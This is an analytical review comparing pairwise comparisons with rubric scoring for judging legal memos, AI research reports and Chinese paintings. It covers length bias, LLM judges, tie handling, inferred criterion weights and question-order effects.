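Checking lawyers' preferences against rubric scores, or the reverse, favors whichever method is used as the standard. Comparisons had this advantage in Liu and colleagues' video study, where preferences were the standard. Agreement among the lawyers isn't enough to show that a method works either, because a panel can agree about something irrelevant.

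Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write at three levels. The prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set them all to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a collection by the legal AI company Harvey, and included writing a memo on what happens to employees' shares in a merger and a list of questions for potential jurors. The model wrote 50 versions of each task at each level, so the results didn't depend on a single text.

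Eleven of the lawyers worked at two large US firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. Their median experience was 10 years. For each task, a lawyer received one version from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or judged the three possible pairs. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, so none used both on the same task.

Attorneys had written the rubrics for Harvey, with between 2 and 26 criteria in each. Most criteria added points, and some deducted points for errors. In the comparisons, lawyers couldn't declare a tie. Their instructions were to go with a slight preference "even if it feels like a coin toss".

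The two methods differ on both dimensions of the two-by-two table, so the study can't show whether a difference in their results comes from comparing outputs or from judging them as a whole.

Asking a model for excellent work doesn't guarantee getting it, so the intended order also needs support. A legal expert reviewed the outputs and found them realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent to good work in 69 of 100 pairs, and good to intermediate in 67 of 100. But GPT-5.4 was also comparing outputs, so the standard isn't completely independent of the two methods.

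### One gap, two sizes

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean Spearman correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 min | 4.7 min |

In the second row, a pair scored by rubric counts as correct if the higher-level output got the higher score, and as half correct if the scores were equal. Comparisons were more accurate on both measures, but the gap is modest on one (12.7 points, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 18.6) and very large on the other.

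The percentages describe single judgments, which were noisy. When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, usually in different versions, they favored the same level only 55% of the time.

For the correlations, Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments of about 17 lawyers per task and method, then ranked the three levels using a Bradley-Terry model for the comparisons and average scores for the rubrics. Pooling turns a small advantage into a large one. If each of 17 lawyers independently has a 66.9% chance of picking the intended output, the majority will be right 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will be right only 64% of the time. The real results were similar, with pooled comparisons putting 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order and pooled rubric scores putting 57% in that order.

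Spearman's correlation then stretches the gap further. Three levels can come in six orders, which have only four possible correlations with the intended one:

| Order | Correlation |
|---|---|
| As intended | 1 |
| Two neighbouring levels swapped | 0.5 |
| One level moved from one end to the other | −0.5 |
| Completely reversed | −1 |

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking therefore halves a task's correlation. The rubrics' 0.150 is only slightly above the 0 expected by chance, while the comparisons' 0.908 means that they produced exactly the right ranking on most tasks.

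The higher figure is for a panel of 17 lawyers. With three, the same calculation gives a correct majority 74% of the time for comparisons and 56% for rubrics. Adding lawyers makes comparisons more accurate if lawyers favor the better output on average. It makes rubric scoring more accurate only if the rubric gives better outputs more points, because averaging can't correct a rubric that measures the wrong things.

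Comparisons also took about 40% as long as rubric scoring. This may be partly because each output appeared in two of the three pairs, so a lawyer had already read both texts by the last pair.

### Why the rubrics did poorly

A rubric can't separate outputs that all get nearly full marks, but this wasn't the problem here. The lawyers' scores covered the whole range. What the scores rarely did was differ between levels on any given criterion. Yang and colleagues took each criterion that earned points and compared the scores of every output at one level with those of every output at another:

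| Levels compared | Higher level got more points | Same points | Higher level got fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |
| Excellent and good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
| Good and intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |

About three quarters of the comparisons were ties. When excellent and intermediate work got different scores, the excellent work got more points only 57% of the time. Some of these differences are noise, because the table compares scores from different lawyers, and one may have been stricter. When more than one lawyer scored the same output, their agreement was moderate (0.44).

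One likely cause of the ties is that many criteria measured completeness. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and matched 67 to the six qualities in the prompt, mostly to completeness. Suppose a rubric gives a point for finding the clause that lets a client leave a contract if the other company is sold. One memo only mentions the clause, while another also explains when the client can use it and what could go wrong. Both get the point, but a lawyer who compares them will probably prefer the second.

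Penalties were another possible cause, since a longer and more ambitious memo has more room for errors, but removing them changed little for the lawyers. In the pooled scores, 60% of the pairs of levels were in the intended order without penalties and 57% with them.

In *SoK*, a review of ways to grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. He adds that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, a difference rubrics are good at recording. A lawyer comparing two of these outputs never had to choose between a thorough but unclear memo and a clear one with gaps.

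The objection has some merit, but varying the qualities together should also have helped the rubrics, because any halo effect would have pushed all of a lawyer's scores towards the intended order. Yang and colleagues also tested outputs with mixed qualities and found a similar advantage for comparisons, but only LLM judges evaluated those outputs.

### Better or just longer?

The most serious problem is that better work was also longer. The median excellent output was twice as long as the intermediate one for the same task. In 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared, the output from the higher level had more words. A program that always chose the longer output would therefore have picked the higher-level one much more often than the lawyers did, and its pooled ranking would have been perfect on all 30 tasks.

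If the lawyers had simply chosen the output with more words, they would have matched the intended order far more often. The size of the gap in length also made little difference. They chose the higher level in 64% of the pairs with the smallest gaps in word count and 66% of those with the largest. But they may still have favored whichever output looked longer, regardless of how much longer it was.

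To test this, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers return to pairs they had already judged. The excellent output stayed the same, but Claude wrote a longer version of the weaker one, which now exceeded the excellent output by about as many words as it had fallen short before. If the excellent memo had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the target for the new version was 2,000.

| Excellent output against | Judgments | Excellent preferred, original lengths | Excellent preferred, lengths reversed |
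|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

With the lengths reversed, lawyers preferred the supposedly weaker work slightly more often than not. To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model:

share preferring excellent, original lengths = 50% + Q + L

share preferring excellent, lengths reversed = 50% + Q − L

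L is the part of the preference associated with length, and Q is the rest. Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%.

The model assumes that reversing the lengths changes the sign of L and does not change Q. That may be wrong, because the text added to double a memo's length can also change its quality. If the added text contained useful analysis, the real difference in quality shrank, and the 66% includes some of that change. If it was padding that made the memo worse, the difference grew, and 66% is too low.

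The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent output 57.0% of the time if both outputs were equally long, which isn't far above the rubrics' 54.2%. Much of the advantage of comparisons might therefore disappear. However, the two figures come from different sets of pairs and lawyers, and the length test covered only comparisons. Longer outputs may also have earned more rubric points, in which case adjusting for length would lower the rubrics' figure too.

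Experience didn't help lawyers find the intended order, which is another reason to doubt the standard. Those with up to seven years of practice chose the higher level in about 74% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in 56%. If the levels measured legal quality accurately, senior lawyers should do at least as well as junior ones. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, but the most experienced group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could also be chance.

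### Is length a bias or part of quality?

Whether a preference for length is a bias depends on what the extra words contain. Completeness was one of the six qualities in the prompt, so excellent work should usually be longer. A memo that covers one more risk may save a client a lot of money. But if two memos give the same advice, the one that takes twice as long to read is worse.

The original prompt told Claude to be concise and not to pad its answers, which makes it more likely that the extra length in the excellent outputs was useful. But the follow-up required a specific word count, which makes padding more likely. If the added text was mostly padding, the lawyers who switched their preference were probably showing a bias. We can't tell whether it was without separately checking what the new versions added.

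Law professors' choices show a similar pattern. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contract law professors made 2,918 forced choices between anonymous answers to students' questions. They preferred the answers of two AI systems to those of their peers about 75% of the time. Of the seven writing features measured, including structure, clarity and confident tone, only length was associated with significantly more wins.

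The AI answers still won more often than these features predicted, so length and style don't seem to explain the whole preference. The rest may come from real differences in content or from unmeasured features of style. It's also unclear how much of the effect of length was bias, because the study didn't vary length separately from content.

Scoring with a rubric may reduce the effect of length. In *JudgmentBench*, a memo scored by rubric earns no extra credit for repeating a point, whereas a lawyer comparing two memos may be impressed by length. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that long answers gained no advantage when LLM judges scored them against a rubric. But judging one text at a time isn't enough to remove the effect, since human graders also give longer exam answers higher grades, according to evidence Nagl cites.

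A cleaner experiment would add text with no new content, such as repeated points and general background, and test whether the padded version wins more often. Another would give every output the same word limit. The excellent memo could then win only if its content were better chosen, although the limit would exclude any benefit of covering more.

### LLM judges with both methods

Yang and colleagues also gave the outputs to eight LLM judges, and all eight recovered the intended order better with comparisons. The table shows the share of pairs that five of these judges and the lawyers put in the intended order.

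| Judge | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored far higher than the lawyers, but its score could reflect either good legal judgment or a bias toward long answers. Judging by word count alone would have scored 99.3%. A Claude model also wrote all the outputs, and other Claude models may apply a similar standard of "excellent".

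A preference for length and formatting may have helped the judges score well. Yang and colleagues tried to predict each judge's choices from surface features such as word count, sentence length and number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.57 for GPT-5.4, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini. The three judges fall in the same order in the table's comparison column, so the judges whose choices were easier to predict from surface features also seemed to be right more often. Three judges are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer who picked a judge by its comparison score might mistakenly be selecting for a preference for length and formatting.

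With rubrics, four of the five models did worse than a coin flip. GPT-5.4 did so because of the penalties. The figures below are average points per output.

| Level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Better outputs earned more points but also lost more, so the excellent ones ended up with the lowest total. Without the penalties, GPT-5.4's pooled scores put 71% of the pairs of levels in the intended order, up from 37% and the same as its pooled comparisons. For this judge, the whole advantage of comparisons on the pooled measure therefore came from the rubric's penalties. That isn't true of the lawyers, whose scores hardly improved without the penalties.

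The penalties may have been justified. If the longer outputs did contain more errors, a client might be right to prefer the shorter ones, and the intended order would be wrong in those cases.

In Landesberg's experiment, which used no rubrics, an LLM judge tied 60% of pairs when it scored outputs and 4% when it compared them. The judge gave overall verdicts both ways, so the experiment avoids the diagonal comparison in *JudgmentBench*.

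Ties are a problem for someone who uses the judge to pick the better of two answers, because a tie means picking at random. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement over random picking each method achieved. Separate scores achieved 21% and comparisons 61%, mostly because comparisons produced fewer ties. When there was a winner, separate scores matched the reference labels 75% of the time and comparisons 81%. Among pairs that had tied on the separate scores, comparisons were correct 66% of the time when the difference between the answers was smallest and 94% when it was largest.

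Rubrics have done better on real exam answers than they did in *JudgmentBench*. In a study by Cope and colleagues that Nagl reviews, GPT-5 graded 205 student answers from four US law exams. Its grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professors' rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only a simple prompt. Comparing answers in pairs with the same rubrics brought no improvement. However, the professors had probably graded with the same or similar rubrics, so using their grades as the standard favored rubrics, much as the standard in *JudgmentBench* may have favored length.

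A rubric can also miss a single error that ruins the whole work. Nagl describes a test by Karp and colleagues on a Polish exam for a public-procurement appeals board. An LLM judge, given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The human examiners scored the same three between 8 and 37 and failed them all for fundamental errors.

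## Research reports ranked overall and judged part by part by the same experts

Hwang and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge AI-written research reports on computer science questions part by part and then rank those reports overall. This makes it possible to compare one person's judgments of the same work under both methods. *JudgmentBench* did not allow that comparison because no lawyer both compared and scored the work for the same task.

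The purpose was to check an automatic benchmark called ScholarQA-CS2. It belongs to *AstaBench* (2025), a collection of tests for AI research agents, and uses an LLM judge to give each report four scores:

- **Relevance:** the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- **Coverage:** the share of necessary points that the report makes, with critical points counting double.
- **Citation recall:** how many of the report's claims have full support from their citations.
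- **Citation precision:** how many of the citations support their claim at least partly.

A report's overall score is the plain average of its four criterion scores. The list of necessary points comes mostly from the reports of the systems under test, which gives those systems a small advantage. When *AstaBench* left five systems out of the pool, one at a time, three of them lost an average of 2.5 points on coverage.

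### Three settings

| | Ranking only | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Assigned at random | Chosen by the expert, in or near her field | Written by the expert, on a topic she knew intimately |
| Number of experts | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Number of questions | 200 | 20 | 25 |
| Pairs of reports | 600 | 60 | 75 |
| Time per set of three reports | 45–50 min | 90 min | 90 min |

In every setting, an expert read reports from three systems and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. Before awarding medals, near-experts and deep experts judged the reports part by part. They flagged irrelevant passages, scored coverage on a five-point scale, then picked five to eight central claims and checked the citations for each.

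The experts earned an average of $31 an hour, so a ranking alone cost about $25 per set, while the longer task, which produced both the ranking and the scores behind it, cost about $47.

### How much credit a tie deserves

Ranking three reports compares three pairs. In the first setting, two experts ranked every set and agreed on 55.0% of pairs, counting it as a disagreement when one expert tied a pair and the other did not. Two lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also agreed 55% of the time, but they had only two options, so guessing would have produced 50% agreement. Guessing produces less agreement when ties are allowed. If each expert tied 15% of pairs at random and split the rest evenly, they would agree 38% of the time.

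Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if a tie against a preference earns half credit. That can't be right if both figures describe the same pairs. The experts gave different verdicts on 45.0% of pairs, so even if every one of those involved a tie, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. The 82.9% would make sense if a tie against a preference earned full credit. In that case, 27.9% of pairs had a tie against a preference and 17.1% had opposite preferences, which gives these results:

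| A tie against a preference earns | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% |
| Half credit | 69% |
| Full credit | 83% |

Full credit is flawed because an expert who called every pair a tie would agree perfectly with everyone. Half credit limits that expert's agreement to 50% on pairs where the other expert has a preference. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, count half an error when a model ties two items that the evaluator ranked, because otherwise a model that gave every item the same score would have no errors. Papers could avoid the problem by publishing the three shares (same verdict, tie against preference, opposite preferences) so that readers could apply whichever rule they liked.

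Automatic scores also need a rule for ties, because two averages are hardly ever exactly equal. Hwang and colleagues called two reports tied if their benchmark scores differed by less than a threshold, which they set so that the benchmark produced ties about as often as the experts did. They gave the benchmark credit only when its verdict matched the experts' verdict. *Ties Matter* (2023) recommends this strict measure for automatic translation metrics because it gives metrics credit for recognizing real ties.

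### Better on systems than on single reports

Here is how the experts and the benchmark ranked the six systems:

| System | Experts | ScholarQA-CS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA | 1 | 1 |
| Small model trained on Asta's answers | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The two rankings agree on 11 of the 15 pairs of systems, which gives a Kendall's tau of (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. Three of the four mismatches involve Elicit. Without it, the rankings agree on nine of the ten remaining pairs, and tau is 0.80. *AstaBench* gives the same two values for its test questions. Hwang and colleagues report 0.40 and 0.70, probably because they averaged the results for two sets of questions.

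Six systems are too few for a firm conclusion. A random order would match the experts' ranking at least as well as the benchmark did about 14% of the time. The choice to leave out Elicit was made after seeing the results, and dropping the system that causes the most disagreement will raise the correlation. There is some justification for leaving it out, though. The researchers put all the reports into one format to hide which system wrote them, so Elicit's reports weren't presented as intended, and experts often found their claims confusing.

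For single reports, tau-b was only 0.25. The benchmark agreed with an expert on 51.6% of pairs, not far below the 55.0% on which two experts agreed with each other. The low figure for single reports therefore partly reflects disagreement among the experts, and averaging over many questions removes some of that noise from the system ranking.

The experts' instructions may have brought their rankings a little closer to the benchmark's scores. According to *AstaBench*, the instructions mentioned citation quality and relevance, which also count toward the benchmark's score, along with more subjective qualities such as flow and organization.

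### Checking one criterion at a time

A developer may also want to know whether the benchmark's coverage score measures coverage. An overall ranking is poor evidence for this, because an expert may prefer a report with less coverage for its better citations. The table shows how often the benchmark's scores agreed with the expert's overall ranking and how often they agreed with her direct judgment of each criterion. In the last row, the direct judgment is the average of her scores on the criteria.

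| Benchmark score | Near-experts: ranking, direct judgment | Deep experts: ranking, direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0%, 58.3% | 25.3%, 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7%, 43.3% | 22.7%, 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3%, 63.3% | 49.3%, 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3%, 50.0% | 49.3%, 50.7% |
| Overall | 65.0%, 66.7% | 57.3%, 58.7% |

The coverage score agreed with near-experts' rankings on 15 of 60 pairs and with their direct judgments of coverage on 35. That difference is too large for the small sample to explain. The overall score matched just one more pair, so the extra 40 minutes add little for someone who only wants to validate the overall score.

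The gain for deep experts is less convincing when measured by tau-b. Their agreement on coverage rose by 35 points, but their tau-b rose only from 0.09 to 0.21, compared with 0.00 to 0.49 for near-experts. Tau-b doesn't count shared ties as agreement. Much of the deep experts' gain may therefore come from pairs that both the expert and the benchmark called equal, while the two still often disagreed about which report was better in other pairs.

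Citation precision hardly improved in either group. The experts had chosen which claims to check, so they and the LLM judge were often judging different sentences. A direct question is a fair test only if the person and the model answer it about the same text. In a follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, 15 AI researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also checked. Their verdicts on full support matched the judge's in 69% of cases, and their verdicts on individual citations matched in 75%. When they disagreed about full support, the judge was more lenient in 85% of cases.

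### Working out each expert's weights

When one person gives both scores and a ranking, we can also work out how much each criterion matters to her. Suppose an expert gives one output 5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, gives another output 4 for both, and ranks the first one higher. If her overall verdict is a weighted average, with a weight of w on accuracy and 1 − w on clarity, then

5w + 2(1 − w) > 4w + 4(1 − w)

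which means that w is above 2/3. Accuracy matters to her more than twice as much as clarity.

A second choice can set an upper limit on w. If she ranks an output with scores of 3 and 5 above one with 4 and 2, w must be below 3/4. If the model is right, these two choices are enough to predict how she would order any other two outputs with whole-number scores from 1 to 5.

Real rankings seldom fit a fixed weight this neatly. Suppose she also ranks an output with 2 and 5 above one with 4 and 3. That requires w to be below 1/2, so no fixed weight fits all her choices. She may value the step from 4 to 5 more than the steps below it. The UTA method, which *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) describes, allows for this. It gives each criterion its own curve from scores to value and looks for the curves that best reproduce the expert's ranking.

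*Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) explains that if the conditions contradict each other, no sum of separate values for the criteria can reproduce the ranking. The simplest case is an expert who ranks one output above another that has higher scores on every criterion. She may have made a mistake, or she may care about something the criteria leave out. With only a few rankings, the more common problem is that many sets of weights fit. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016) describes methods that keep all these sets and draw only the conclusions that hold for every set.

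In the earlier example with three experts, Expert 2 ranked C above B, which implies a weight of more than half on accuracy. Expert 3 ranked B above A, which implies a weight of less than half on accuracy. Expert 1's ranking fits any weights, because no output in it was better than another on one criterion and worse on the other. We can infer an expert's weights only from outputs that involve such a trade-off.

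Asking experts how important each criterion is would be simpler, but their answers may not help. In research on life satisfaction, *Individual Importance Weighting of Domain Satisfaction Ratings does Not Increase Validity* found no benefit from weighting people's scores by the importance they gave to each area of life.

### When a weighted average misleads

With more data, analysts usually use regression to find the weights that best predict overall verdicts from the separate scores. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* describes this approach, called policy capturing, for business decisions. The usual version assumes that the overall verdict is a weighted average of the scores, and Kitch and Shah prove that this assumption can make one criterion look more important than another even when the evaluator treats them exactly alike.

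Suppose an expert approves a memo only if it is both accurate and clear. She sees 50 memos that are both, 10 that are only accurate and 40 that are only clear. If we fit

verdict = a₁ × accuracy + a₂ × clarity

with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the best-fitting weights are 0.69 for accuracy and 0.17 for clarity. Accuracy seems four times as important, but only because the expert rejected more memos that were clear and inaccurate than memos that were accurate and unclear.

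Kitch and Shah's remedy assumes only that a higher score never makes the verdict worse, and it stays close to a weighted average unless the data contradict it. It needs a lot of data to improve much on ordinary regression. In simulations where the lowest weighted score determined the verdict, ordinary regression's error was 13 times as large as the remedy's with 1,000 judgments but only 1.2 times as large with 50, which is closer to the number a small panel will usually provide.

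Differences in how reviewers weight criteria can affect which papers are accepted. Kitch and Shah also analysed reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference whose reviewers score each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution before giving an overall rating. Contribution was by far the best predictor of the overall rating. Using a simplified model of how the conference chooses papers, they estimated that nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer converted the three scores into a rating in the same way.

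Hwang and colleagues found signs that their experts also had different priorities. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. The importance of the experts' scores for organization and flow varied from person to person.

These correlations don't directly measure how much each expert cares about each criterion. If three reports have equally good citations, citation scores can't predict the ranking, even for an expert who cares about little else. The sample is also very small, with at most 30 pairs of reports per expert. And because only one expert judged each set part by part, we can't tell how much of the difference between experts comes from the reports they read.

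*DRBench Pro* (2026) has a better design for this purpose. Three annotators with PhD-level expertise independently rated the same six reports for each of 12 research questions, scoring breadth, depth and overall quality from 1 to 10. An analyst could compare how the annotators weighed breadth against depth, but the paper averages their scores, which hides any differences.

### Does deeper expertise change the verdict?

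In Hwang and colleagues' study, the overall score matched 57.3% of deep experts' rankings and 65.0% of near-experts'. One might expect the opposite from a good benchmark, since deep experts presumably make fewer mistakes. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the LLM judge can imitate a general researcher but not a specialist.

The gap is smaller than its standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be chance. The groups also differed in more than expertise, since the deep experts wrote their own questions, a mathematician joined their group, and the system Falcon replaced Elicit. Removing Elicit should have raised agreement, though, which makes the lower figure a little more interesting.

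Another exercise gives a better idea of how expertise might affect judgments. Hwang and colleagues took the 10 questions from each setting on which expert and benchmark disagreed most, and showed the experts 151 passages where their relevance judgments differed from the LLM judge's. The experts also saw the judge's reasons when available. They could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch, while deep experts usually called the difference subjective.

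Hwang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004 for this difference. Their test seems to treat the 151 passages as independent, although they come from 20 questions and at most five people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. It is still plausible that people who know less about a topic are more easily swayed by a confident explanation. A panel that sees an LLM judge's reasons before answering may therefore be a poor check on the judge.

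The problem with weighted averages can also affect studies of expertise. An earlier study of engineering proposals found that evaluators with expertise in only one of two relevant fields gave more weight to novelty than those with expertise in both. Kitch and Shah show that such a result could appear even if the opposite were true, depending on which combinations of novelty and feasibility each group saw.

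Depth of expertise may matter less when choosing a method. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues found that comparisons had a similar advantage over rubrics for lawyers with different amounts of experience. But a lawyer with many years of practice may not know the subject of a particular report.

### Close systems lower agreement

Agreement also depends on which systems are in the study. Hwang and colleagues recalculated their figures for smaller groups of systems:

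| Systems | Two experts agree | Benchmark agrees with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One good, one average, one poor | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same benchmark looks excellent in the last row and poor in the first. Other studies of research reports, some with only three or four systems, had found 68% to 84% agreement between experts. Hwang and colleagues attribute their lower figure partly to treating ties strictly and partly to comparing several systems of similar quality.

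In the last row, the benchmark agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other, but it may not judge reports better than they do. Suppose each expert prefers the better system's report 84% of the time, with the rest split between ties and the opposite choice. Two experts will then agree about 72% of the time, while a program that always picks the better system's report, without reading either one, will match an expert 84% of the time.

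The table also exaggerates the effect somewhat, because Hwang and colleagues used the experts' own rankings to decide which systems were far apart. The experts are bound to agree more about systems that their rankings separated clearly.

### Scores that come before the ranking

Near-experts and deep experts always scored the parts of each report before ranking the reports overall. If the scoring changed their rankings, the weights we infer from those rankings reflect both the experts' priorities and the procedure.

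Some surveys have found that question order has a large effect on answers. *Effect of Item Order on Certain Psychometric Properties* cites a study that asked people how happy they were in general and how happy they were with their dating life. The answers had a correlation of 0.16 when the general question came first and 0.55 when it came second. Thinking about dating first apparently made it a bigger part of the general answer. The paper also cites a study that found little effect of order.

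*Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* notes that specific answers tend to stay stable while general ones shift. General answers can move closer to the specific ones, as in the happiness study, or further away, for example when people leave out what they have already said.

Consumer research has examples of the second kind. *How Does Rating Specific Features of an Experience Alter Consumers' Overall Evaluations* (Mehr and Simmons, 2024) reports ten experiments in which people gave a poor experience a higher overall rating if they also rated specific features, such as a restaurant's food and service. People seemed reluctant to count a bad feature against the experience twice. Their overall ratings also became worse predictors. Open-ended comments about the same features didn't have this effect, so a panel might be safer writing notes than giving scores before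 an overall verdict. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also found that hotel guests who rated more attributes gave higher and less extreme overall ratings.

Those studies used ratings. A ranking can't become more generous, because one report must still come last unless there are ties, but judging the parts first could still change which report wins. There is a hint of this in Hwang and colleagues' data. When experts only ranked the reports, their rankings matched the benchmark's coverage score on 47.3% of pairs and citation precision on 42.3%. When they had judged the parts first, the match was about 25% for coverage in both groups and around 50% for citation precision. Checking citations claim by claim may have led experts to give them more weight in the final ranking, but the questions and the thresholds for ties also differed.

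Reversing the order has its own drawback, because experts who have just awarded a gold medal may adjust their scores to justify it. Correlations between the scores won't reliably reveal this halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to measure the halo in human essay scores after accounting for real quality, and its estimates for the same raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

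A better solution is to have a random half of the panel rank first and the other half score first. If the implied weights differ between the halves by more than chance would explain, the order matters. With five experts, it would be more practical for each to alternate between the two orders from one question to the next.

The order of the criteria should also vary, including for LLM judges. When *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) changed the order of eight criteria for judging business ventures, GPT-4o's average scores shifted significantly on all eight and GPT-5's on five.

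## Combining scores and rankings: paintings, grant proposals and audio

Hwang and colleagues collected scores and rankings from the same experts, but used them separately to check a benchmark. Researchers can also merge the two into one result, using the rankings to help determine the order and the scores to show how good each output is. The difficulty is deciding how much each should count when they conflict.

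### The same experts score and compare paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, built a dataset called PPAINT from 150 Chinese paintings. These were not AI outputs, so the results may not carry over to legal memos or chatbot answers. Separate groups of five specialists from fine-arts academies judged 50 flower-and-bird paintings, 50 landscapes and 50 figure paintings. Each expert judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, first with scores from 1 to 5 and then, after a two-day break, by comparing paintings two at a time, with ties allowed. The design is unusually clean because the people, paintings and questions stayed the same, so the two methods differ only in whether experts scored or compared the paintings, which are the two rows of the two-by-two table.

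Before scoring, the experts studied reference paintings for each score level, and could look at them again at any time. They still used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Each panel judged a different category of painting, which may explain some of this variation, but probably not all of it.

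The table shows how well the experts agreed, averaged over the 15 combinations of category and criterion.

| Measure of agreement | Preferences | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| All five experts give the same answer | 42.4% of pairs | 5.7% of paintings |
| The same, with scores converted into preferences | 42.4% of pairs | 28.7% of pairs |
| Krippendorff's alpha, with scores converted into preferences | 0.373 | 0.309 |

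The second row makes preferences look far better than they are. A comparison has three possible answers and a score has five, so experts are more likely to agree by chance when they compare. If five people chose between two paintings by flipping coins and never called a tie, they would all choose the same painting 6.25% of the time. The real experts all gave the same score less often than that.

W isn't an entirely even comparison either. Zhao and colleagues combined about 24 comparisons per painting to get a ranking from each expert's preferences, which reduces noise, but the ranking from her scores uses only one score per painting. The last two rows are fairer because they compare single judgments of the same pairs, and preferences still do better.

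Two features of the study may have favored preferences. The experts had already scored every painting by the time they compared them. All 15 also chose the first painting in a pair more than half the time, one of them in 70% of comparisons. Unless the better painting tended to come first, this suggests a shared habit of choosing the first one, which would raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment.

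The comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time and the scores took 7. On average, two experts' rankings had a correlation of 0.74 when based on preferences and 0.62 when based on scores. By a rough estimate using the Spearman-Brown formula, nine experts' average scores would be about as reliable as five experts' preferences, and would take about 4 hours per category instead of 36.

Comparing so many pairs is especially wasteful if the goal is only to find the best few. Goldberger and Rudi suggest starting with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find the likely winners, then gradually switching to comparisons between them. Ten finalists make only 45 pairs, while PPAINT's experts compared 612 pairs in each category. Goldberger and Rudi also warn that a program that chooses what to ask next will request too many ratings if it is designed to reduce uncertainty of any kind. Ratings,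 unlike comparisons, contain information about the average quality of all the items, but knowing that average doesn't help to pick the best ones.

Fageot and colleagues also found that combining the two methods can beat using either alone on the same budget when the top items matter most and the comparisons focus on them. Both papers tested their methods on simulated raters, which follow the model's assumptions more closely than people do.

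### Anchoring an order to a scale

Comparisons alone don't place paintings on a scale, so Zhao and colleagues used anchors, which are paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on. For each category and criterion, they looked for two anchors at each of levels 2, 3 and 4, choosing the paintings with the least disagreement. Some groups had too few suitable paintings, so the number of anchors ranged from three to six.

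The comparisons then determined the order through Elo ratings, a system from chess. After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and the change is larger if the result is unexpected. The program went through all the pairs 150 times. After each pass, it moved every anchor's rating 15% of the way back to the value that matched its score. The other paintings' ratings changed only through comparisons, but some of those were with anchors, which kept the whole set of ratings from drifting.

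A final formula turns each rating, q, into a score between 1 and 5:

score = 1 + 4 × σ(a × q + b)

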